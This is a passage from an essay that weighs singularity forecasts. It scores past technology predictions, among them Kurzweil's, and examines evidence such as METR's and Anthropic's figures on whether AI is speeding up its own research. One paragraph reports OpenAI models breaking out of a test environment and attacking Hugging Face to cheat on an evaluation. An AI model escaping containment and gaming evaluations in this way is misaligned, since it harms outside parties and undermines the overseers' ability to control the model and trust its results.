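| Moravec (1988) | Brain-scale computing for $1,000 | By 2030 | The hardware came early |
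| Vinge (1993) | The means to create superhuman intelligence | By 2023 | Passed; open to argument |
| Vinge (1993) | Superhuman intelligence itself | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | AI that can do everything a human being can | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

Good's forecast failed. The hardware Moravec predicted arrived ahead of schedule, since an ordinary graphics card now performs more than ten trillion operations a second, but that hardware alone does not produce a human-level mind. Either he underestimated the brain's computing power or, as Lanier argued, the hard part was the software.

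Vinge's forecast for 2023 is harder to judge. He wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. If somebody creates it in 2029 using methods that existed in 2023, a defender could say that he was right. His other forecast is easier to test, because he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

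A singularity can happen only once, so until it does, every forecast whose date has passed is a failure, whether the event comes in 2030 or never. In 1900, every expired prediction of the aeroplane had failed, yet the Wright brothers flew three years later. The dates that Adams and Good missed show that both men expected too much too soon, but they are little evidence of how far ahead people can predict in general. To judge that, researchers need forecasts of many different things, including some that came true.

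### How often forecasts of technology come true

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts independently grade each forecast on a five-point scale. Grades 1 and 2 meant the innovation had materialized, 3 that it still might, and 4 and 5 that the forecast was wrong or absurd. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better.

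About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The judges gave their best grades to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts directly to homes, and lasers with many uses. They gave their worst to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap defences against ballistic missiles. Forecasts had to come true on time, so an innovation that arrived in 2005 would have counted as a miss. Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, a much higher share than in other fields.

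Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than their results justified. They wrote that responsible people thought each innovation very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, used a second list in the book to show that they were claiming more than a good chance for most of the items. Kahn and Wiener described the 25 "less likely" possibilities on that list as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities from about 17 per cent (five to one against) to about 83 per cent (five to one on). Since they thought the hundred main forecasts more likely than these, they must have put each of them above 83 per cent.

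Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation where Muehlhauser worked, wanted to test people who had thought about the future but were not famous for getting it right. He commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb took predictions only from their non-fiction, of which it collected about a third, and scored each as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. It also rated how far each prediction departed from what people believed at the time. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for forecasts that looked at least thirty years ahead. The table leaves out the ambiguous forecasts, and its column on the effects of technology is the total minus the forecasts about what technology could do.

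| Writer | All forecasts correct | What technology could do | Its effects on the economy and culture | Difficult forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov's successes include a 1964 forecast that by 2014 people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read books, but he also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Some of Heinlein's successes were easy, such as his forecast that nobody would travel through time.

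Gavin Leech, who led the scoring, wrote in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022) that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". The scores are less certain than they look. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time frame of the same writer's dated predictions. It also left out 69 forecasts as ambiguous or near misses. If these had all counted as wrong, the three writers' combined score would have been 37 per cent instead of 44.

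An older study, Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), found similar results. It compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise improved accuracy only a little at best, and expertise in the particular subject did not help at all.

Karnofsky concludes that people often get 40 to 50 per cent of their interesting predictions right but present them with far too much confidence. This seems fair, but the figure depends partly on how bold the forecasters chose to be. A forecaster can score nearly 100 per cent by predicting that wars will continue, or close to zero by predicting the date of the next earthquake. Muehlhauser notes that nobody in 1967 polled experts on the same hundred innovations, so we cannot tell how surprising the successes would have seemed.

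None of these percentages applies directly to a singularity forecast, which concerns both computers and their effects on human affairs. Kahn and Wiener did best on computers, but Wise found that predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Arb's data show the same difference. The three writers were right about what technology could do in 110 of 216 cases (51 per cent), but about its effects in only 61 of 173 (35 per cent). The record therefore gives more support to a forecast that machines will design better machines than to a forecast that they will transform human life by a given year.

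### Dates for human-level AI

Kahn and Wiener's successful forecasts about computing mostly extended things that already existed, such as computers in offices, but there was no machine with human-level intelligence to extend. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined this harder kind of forecast in *How We're Predicting AI*, using a database of 257 AI predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, usually the one the forecaster had named or the middle of a range.

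Experts' predicted dates for AI were commonly fifty years apart, so at least one date in each such pair must be wrong by 25 years or more. Their predictions also did not differ visibly from those of journalists and amateurs. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 from non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and these had typically put AI about the same distance away.

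This resemblance suggests that forecasters in every period have relied on similar habits of thought. It also shows that an expert's choice of twenty years adds little information to the expert's arguments. The recent forecasters may still be right, because somebody who always predicts "twenty years" will eventually be correct.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that believers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, a motive IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report had emphasized. They could estimate the forecaster's remaining life for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these placed AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so this bias was not strong in the group.

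They argue that the results were poor because nobody forecasting human-level AI was getting the quick, repeated feedback that teaches experts to judge well. They also distinguish progress that needs only steady work, which managers can often estimate, from progress that needs an insight. Mathematicians, for example, rarely announce when they will prove a famous conjecture. Forecasters who use Moore's law to predict a date for AI assume that steady work will be enough, often without defending that assumption. Moravec's early hardware illustrates this well.

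Their complaint about feedback is somewhat weaker now, because forecasters can compare their predictions with what new systems can do several times a year. These comparisons test predictions about the next year or two much better than predictions about 2045.

### Kurzweil's score and other people's

Kurzweil has given critics an unusual number of predictions to check. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he wrote in the 1990s, contains long lists of them for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own predictions for 2009. He counted 147 and called 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent of the total.

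Stuart Armstrong wanted graders with no stake in the outcome, so in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) he divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. They rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers rated 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false.

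He later did the same for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements, and the results were worse. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the volunteers called 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false, and could not decide about the rest.

Much of the gap between 86 per cent and 42 per cent comes from loose wording. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, citing music players that people pinned to their blouses and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Most people would not describe a telephone in a pocket as embedded in clothing. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, which is true if cameras and music players count as portable computers. He counted each core of a processor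 as a computer to show that people would soon have a dozen computers on or around their bodies.

In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that "by 2010 computers will disappear", becoming so small that people would have them in their clothes and surroundings. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* mocked this by inviting readers to look for the computer they were using. Kurzweil could reply that he never meant every computer would vanish, and that tiny processors are everywhere. But the prediction is correct only on this weakest reading, so it should get credit only for that weaker claim.

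Kurzweil has a fair complaint too, that the volunteers grading his predictions may not know that a technology exists. He had predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye, and critics called this false although some American military units were already using them. A reader who commented on Armstrong's results suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and seeing how many changed their minds, which would separate disputes about facts from disputes about words.

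A forecaster's record also depends on how graders count predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A grader who counts these separately records one miss and one hit, so the cautious prediction offsets the bold one, while a grader who combines them records only a miss. Similarly, if three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, one mistaken idea can count as one error or four.

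### When being late counts as being wrong

Kurzweil expected the 12 predictions he called essentially correct to come true within a year or two. He argues that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries, not just slightly early.

One of Kurzweil's failed forecasts was that a supercomputer would be capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. A critic called this laughably wrong. In 2010 the fastest machine in the world ran at about an eighth of that speed, but IBM was already building one that would reach it and expected it to start work in 2012. A quantity that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years, so Kurzweil was right that the delay was short, although the critic was right about the size of the error in 2010.

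Kurzweil applies the same reasoning to his best-known wager. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil also made a film in which an AI character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. In that case, he suggests, Kapor would win the bet, but Kurzweil would have been much closer about what machines can do.

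A few years' delay would hardly affect the claim that human-level AI is possible and near, but it would count against Kurzweil's more distinctive claim that exponential trends let him predict with fair precision when inventions will arrive. He also needs to say in advance how much delay he will accept. If he would count arrival in 2033 as essentially correct, a critic will want to know whether he would say the same of 2040 or 2060.

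The poor results for 2019 suggest that some of Kurzweil's errors grow the further ahead he predicts. If he were always ten years early, his predictions for 2019 would come true in 2029, and the singularity he expects in 2045 would arrive in 2055. If he instead expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does, his 1999 predictions for 2019 would come true in 2039, and his 2005 prediction for 2045 would come true in 2085. The 2009 and 2019 lists contained different statements and were graded by different people, so comparing them cannot show which pattern is right, or whether there is a pattern at all.

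Some forecasts failed outright rather than coming true late. In his 2001 essay on accelerating returns, Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. US life expectancy was then rising by about a fifth of a year annually, and the rise did not speed up. Volunteers also unanimously judged five of his predictions for 2019 false, all about virtual reality or simulated touch. One of the most successful predictions was that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

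A reader of Armstrong's post noticed in 2020 that Kurzweil had generally overestimated changes in hardware and biology, while his forecasts about software had done better. His forecasts of speech recognition, automatic captions and translation in ordinary conversation had come true within the previous few years, later than a fair grader in 2015 might have guessed. Lanier expected nearly the opposite pattern. The pattern also fits poorly with Kurzweil's method, which starts from hardware.

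Armstrong judged from the 2009 list that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. Even a score of 30 per cent may be respectable for a ten-year list with many specific claims, but Kurzweil scored himself at 86 per cent when others scored him at 30 to 42, so he is not a reliable judge of how far to trust his next forecast.

### Lists of failures

Pinker's 2008 list and the World Economic Forum's *10 predictions for the future that got it wildly wrong* (2016) contain only failures, so neither shows how often forecasts fail. Of the hundred innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast, about 45 succeeded and about 55 did not, so a critic could accurately list ten failures and an admirer ten successes.

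When Lanier cited a forecast that *Time* magazine had got wrong in 1966, Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that a single bad forecast was not a compelling argument against every discussion of trends. Lanier had also pointed out that dinosaurs did not keep getting bigger. Kurzweil answered that greater size may or may not help an animal, but more computing for the same price is always an advantage, so people have a continuing reason to pursue it.

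Kurzweil's reply about *Time* is right, but he then supported his own side with a list of successes. He recalled that sceptics in the mid-1980s dismissed the internet because it had only tens of thousands of nodes. The number was doubling every year, so in ten years it would grow about a thousandfold, to tens of millions. That trend held, but Kurzweil chose the example because it did, so it is no better than the *Time* forecast as evidence of how often trends hold.

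In 2010 Kurzweil again complained about the selection of his predictions. One critic had listed three accurate ones and five supposedly false ones, leaving out almost all of the 127 that Kurzweil considered right or nearly right. Here too, the proper remedy is to grade the whole list. Armstrong's volunteers did so, and their grades supported neither the critic's selection nor Kurzweil's score.

### Sceptics who were wrong

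The World Economic Forum list begins with a prediction from 1903 that the horse was here to stay and the car only a fad. Like many of the best-known failed forecasts, it came from a sceptic. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who believed that nobody would ever build a plane bigger than the 247, which carried ten people.

Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions of no change in the forecasts of 1890 to 1940. This does not support treating "nothing much will change" as the safe answer when the future is uncertain. A sceptic who expects no singularity by 2045 may be right, but needs a reason beyond caution.

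Optimists and skeptics about AI have both misjudged its progress. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes an example of each among its case studies. The founders of the field, planning their 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, hoped for significant advances from a single summer's work, which was far too optimistic. In the following decade the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued, with good reason, that researchers were exaggerating their progress. But he also belittled the chess programs of the day, and in 1967 he lost a game to one. Thirty years later a computer beat the world chess champion, a year before the deadline Kurzweil had set.

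Recent forecasters have made the same kind of mistake in numerical forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-range questions. One question was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 per cent and the experts at 8.6 per cent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025.

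One surprise does not prove a forecaster is poor, since events with a 2 per cent chance should happen about one time in fifty. But the errors have continued in the same direction. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reported that recent benchmark results suggested the institute's median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The institute's panel still puts artificial general intelligence at about 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century. If the panel underestimates results a year ahead, its long-range date may be too late as well, though benchmarks could also be easier to master than the work the definition requires.

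### Fast forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasts of rapid change have also proved too fast. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon become superintelligent. In early 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they had predicted, though most of their qualitative predictions were on track.

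At two-thirds of the pace, three years of the scenario would take four and a half, moving its main events from 2027 to around 2029. That delay is substantial for a government with a deadline but small for someone deciding whether to believe in an intelligence explosion. The scenario was also never the whole group's central estimate, since some members already expected later dates. The grading is still useful because the forecasters wrote down numbers and then reported missing them.

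On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can estimate when a given event will happen, and the site combines the estimates. In 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, the combined forecast for "weakly general AI" was around 2026. By July 2026 it was August 2028. The date had moved back by about two years, but the expected wait had shrunk from about three years to two. The question requires one system to pass several named tests, so the date can slip because nobody has run them. The site's forecast for a more demanding "first general AI system" was October 2032, about 18 years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect.

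Forecasters should move a date later when the expected event has not happened, so a receding date is not always a bad sign. It becomes one when the date recedes by a year every year, as the "twenty years away" forecasts did for decades. The Metaculus date has receded more slowly.

### What a poor record is worth

A base rate, the share of similar past cases that turned out a given way, is a sensible starting estimate for a new forecast, but it is hard to decide which cases are similar. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts give a base rate of 45 per cent for technology in general and 80 per cent for computers. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 give 24 per cent, and the dated forecasts of human-level AI that had expired by 2012 give zero. For a forecast as bold as a singularity by 2045, a doubter might reasonably start at 20 per cent.

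Evidence then changes that estimate. Suppose that 20 out of 100 forecasts of this kind are true, and that some piece of evidence turns up for 80 per cent of the true ones but only 10 per cent of the false ones. It will turn up for 16 true forecasts and 8 false ones. Of the 24 forecasts that have this evidence, 16 are true, or 67 per cent, so evidence can make a forecast more likely than not even when most forecasts of its kind are false.

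The result still depends on the starting point, and just as much on the strength of the evidence. With a base rate of 5 per cent, the same evidence gives only about 30 per cent, and with a base rate of 45 per cent it gives 87 per cent. If the evidence were only twice as likely when the forecast is true as when it is false, the doubter who began at 20 per cent would end at 33 per cent.

Believers and sceptics can therefore argue about how likely an intelligence explosion was to begin with, or about how strongly the evidence favours one, and the second argument is usually more productive. People would expect to see AI systems that write good programs on the way to an intelligence explosion, but they would also see them if progress levelled off next year. Such systems may therefore be much less than eight times likelier under one view than under the other. A second, independent piece of eight-to-one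 evidence would raise the probability from 67 per cent to 94, but benchmarks that measure much the same ability are not independent, so citing many of them does not multiply the effect.

The record of past forecasts counts more against Kurzweil than against Chalmers. Kurzweil's misses are direct evidence against his method of dating inventions, and they give readers good reason to add decades to his 2045 date for the singularity. Chalmers's argument includes no such dates. A century of bad forecasts may give readers some initial doubt about it, but does not show that any of its premises is false. Its weakest premise is that each generation of machines can build a much better one, and the best evidence on that comes from how developers now use AI systems to build their successors.

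## Whether AI is now speeding up its own development

In 2025 and 2026 several leaders of technology companies announced that the singularity had begun. Most of them meant something weaker than machines improving themselves as Good described. Self-improvement of that kind would be stronger evidence against the critics than any forecast.

### Announcements that the singularity has begun

Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a June blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, that "the takeoff has started". He had heard from scientists that AI made them two or three times more productive, and he thought its most significant use might be to speed up AI research itself. He conceded that this was different from a system rewriting its own code without help, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expected the change to feel manageable, with progress following a smooth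 curve and people in the 2030s still loving their families and swimming in lakes. This is close to Kurzweil's picture and far from Vinge's, in which nobody can predict what comes next.

In July 2026 Altman said more bluntly on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connected the remark with an incident earlier that month, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this did not prove a singularity, because the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could shut them down. Jackson is right about the incident, but a singularity doesn't require machines to escape human control, since the ones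 Good described could improve one another very quickly while doing exactly what their owners asked.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a fuller case in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, and published the text in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026). He uses "singularity" to mean AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and he said 2026 had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". As evidence, he said that AI systems had proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, done much of the design work for some drugs now in trials, and begun to operate laboratory equipment remotely.

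These examples show machines contributing to science. But Clark expects the pace of science as a whole to rise "in the coming years", so the acceleration that defines his singularity is still largely a forecast. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reported in May that he put the chance of an AI system training a more powerful successor with no human involved at 30 per cent by 2027 and 60 per cent by the end of 2028. He thinks the singularity has begun, but that full recursive self-improvement is probably still to come.

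Jeremy Kahn's Fortune article *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) collected other statements. Elon Musk said in January that people had entered the singularity. The founders of the payments company Stripe told investors in August that it had begun on 1 January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautiously placed humanity in its "foothills". Most of these people run companies that could profit if investors believe them, and Anthropic's own shares began trading on 19 November (*The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares*, The Business Times, 2026). Their statements may be right but are not enough evidence on their own.

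### When self-improvement runs away

A feedback loop does not always lead to an explosion. Clark himself pointed out that for half a century most countries have employed more and more researchers while the productivity of research has fallen. Machines that do research could face the same problem, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

A simple model shows when the process would run away. Let A be the capability of AI systems, and suppose that AI does all the research, so that research effort is proportional to A. Let β measure how fast improvements get harder to find as A rises. The growth rate of A is then

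(dA/dt)/A = kA^(1−β)

where k is a constant. The larger research effort multiplies the growth rate by A, and the increasing difficulty divides it by A^β. Each doubling of capability therefore takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before.

If β is 1, the two effects cancel and capability grows exponentially. If β is below 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and if β is above 1, it falls. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

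| β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 40 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 75 years |

Ten doublings are a gain of about a thousandfold. When β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the previous one, so infinitely many would fit into about 41 months. When β is 1.5, each takes about 1.41 times as long, so machines would still be improving themselves, but not explosively.

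Nothing physical can double infinitely often in 41 months. If β is 0.5 but developers need at least two months to train and test a system twice as capable as the last, the limit would take effect at the seventh doubling, which would take about six weeks under the model. From then on, each doubling would take two months. The growth rate would stop rising, but capability would still increase 64-fold every year until developers ran short of something else. Critics who say that no growth can be infinite are therefore right about the mathematics, but this does little to make the process safe or slow.

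Other bottlenecks could prevent the explosion. AI research needs ideas and also computing power for experiments, and the supply of chips may not keep up with the capability of the systems. Suppose research effort then grows only in proportion to A^0.4. With β still at 0.5, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.1), and each doubling takes 7 per cent longer than the last. Pinker's argument about slow experiments and Lanier's about software both imply that such bottlenecks are severe. Nobody has measured β, or the effect of the bottlenecks, well enough to calculate whether an explosion will happen.

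### Time horizons and the Epoch index

One way to look for acceleration is to track the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and its time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. According to The Decoder, the time horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to roughly 12 hours for the best models of spring 2026, which is more than ten doublings.

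In January 2026 METR estimated that the doubling time had been 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic were closer to four months. The model predicts that the doubling time will shorten when β is below 1. But companies were also spending far more on computing power, which could have shortened the doubling time without any feedback from AI.

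The measure then became unreliable, because models could complete nearly all of METR's tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, evaluators need many tasks that are too long for it. Without them, a small change in the shape of the fitted curve can move the estimate by many hours. In May METR gave the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours", and it considers measurements above that level unreliable with its current tasks. Adding longer tasks takes a lot of skilled labour, because people have to do them first. Fifty tasks of 100 hours each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, still reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

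The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it is less affected when models reach the top scores on a few of them. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch calculates that the score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year. Equal steps on the index could represent equal percentage gains in capability, so a straight line may still reflect exponential growth. But a runaway process should bend the line upwards, and the line for the best publicly known models had not curved upwards by September.

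That month the technology writer Ramez Naam asked in the title of an essay where the "intelligence explosion" was. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His question is a good challenge to anyone who treats rising benchmark scores as proof of runaway self-improvement.

### Anthropic's figures on its own research

Benchmarks measure finished models, whereas the feedback loop runs through the work of building them. Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro described that work at Anthropic in a June 2026 essay. The Insider's *Компания Anthropic, создавшая Claude, призвала притормозить развитие ИИ*, a Russian-language report on it, gives these figures for Claude, the company's family of AI models:

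- Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, as of May 2026.
- It succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended and difficult tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier.
- It made the training code for a small language model run about 52 times faster. An experienced researcher could achieve about a fourfold gain in several hours.

In September Anthropic added that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. All these figures are self-reported. The figures for Claude's share depend on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led.

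The share of code is easy to misread, because code is only one part of research. The June essay acknowledged that Claude did well once a person had set the goal but did worse on more abstract requests, and it called this weakness the main barrier to a system that could build its own successor. PostTrainBench measures how well AI systems fine-tune other models, a task closer to building a successor. In May, the best systems reached about half the score of the versions that people had built.

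Clark told his audience in Bangkok that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. This need not make progress ten times faster. Suppose that writing code used to take 56 per cent of the time needed to improve a model, and now takes a tenth as long. If the rest of the work takes as long as before, the whole job goes about twice as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the whole job would go only about 2.3 times as fast.

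### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outside researchers have since tried to measure the actual gain. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company. They reviewed its data on staffing, computing power and the performance of its released and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

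METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered this estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own benchmark index gave a figure of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

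METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, AI would account for 0.8 of the additional unit, and the company would be making 1.2 units without it. But the researchers thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration started.

Employees believed the effect was much larger. In informal polls, some estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight, because employees had put little effort into them and because a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

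The twofold estimate comes from tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. The result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an anonymous blog post, summarises two explanations that METR offered for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

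Readers also cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. It helps that METR disclosed them and that McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

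In September, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz traces how the estimates then rose in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, the documentation for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 by adding newer internal models. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump, with progress at the old pace before and after it. Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further than he does, and thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. I give METR's figure more weight than the September finding because it uses later data, but it does not establish that the faster pace will last, since most of the difference comes from a few recent models.

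An intelligence explosion would require the rate of progress to keep rising, from two years' progress in one year to perhaps four and then eight, so even a lasting twofold acceleration would not be enough. If improvements get harder to find, a single doubling of research effort speeds up progress only temporarily, because researchers use up the easier ideas. The rate can then stay high only if research effort keeps growing. METR compared one recent period with one earlier period, which cannot show whether the rate will keep rising.

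METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research. The people METR interviewed said that AI was still mainly assisting researchers rather than working alone. The model's assumption that AI does all the research is therefore not yet true, even at a company where the feedback is unusually strong.

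### Economic tests

A singularity that transforms human affairs should eventually appear in economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed ways to look for one. In his analysis, growth can accelerate if information technology easily substitutes for other inputs, such as labour and buildings, because businesses then shift production towards computing as computer prices fall. Otherwise, those other inputs hold growth back, however good computers become.

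Nordhaus tested whether a singularity was near partly by checking whether spending on computing rises as its price falls. If the price falls by 10 per cent and businesses buy only 5 per cent more computing, their spending on it falls by 5.5 per cent, and computing becomes a smaller part of the economy. If they buy 20 per cent more, their spending rises by 8 per cent. Nordhaus also looked for faster productivity growth and for a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. He concluded that a singularity was not near, but his data predate current AI systems, so economists would need to run his tests again.

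Revenue does suggest that customers want much more AI as it improves. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. More revenue also pays for more computing power, which could ease one of the constraints on research.

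But total growth can accelerate without any company growing faster. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If a company with revenue of 90 grows 3.5-fold every year and one with revenue of 10 grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second. The combined rate rises because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total.

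Stripe's evidence is also about business activity. The company told Kahn that new sign-ups had risen 50 per cent in a year and that the number of firms using its service to incorporate had more than doubled. An analysis of US census data found about 20 per cent more one-person firms since 2025, while larger firms formed at roughly the same rate as before. AI may well have made it easier to start a business alone, but these figures do not yet show that the economy as a whole is producing more from the same labour and capital, as Nordhaus's productivity test requires.

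Clark's economic scenario is modest by the standards of a singularity. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists modelled an extreme case in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is 43 per cent growth in four years, or about 9.4 per cent a year, a rate that would double the economy in just under eight years. Such growth would be astonishing for a rich country, but economists could still describe it with ordinary models. In the same lecture, Clark quoted Vinge's description of a singularity as the point where people must discard their models.

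### Whether a singularity is near or inevitable

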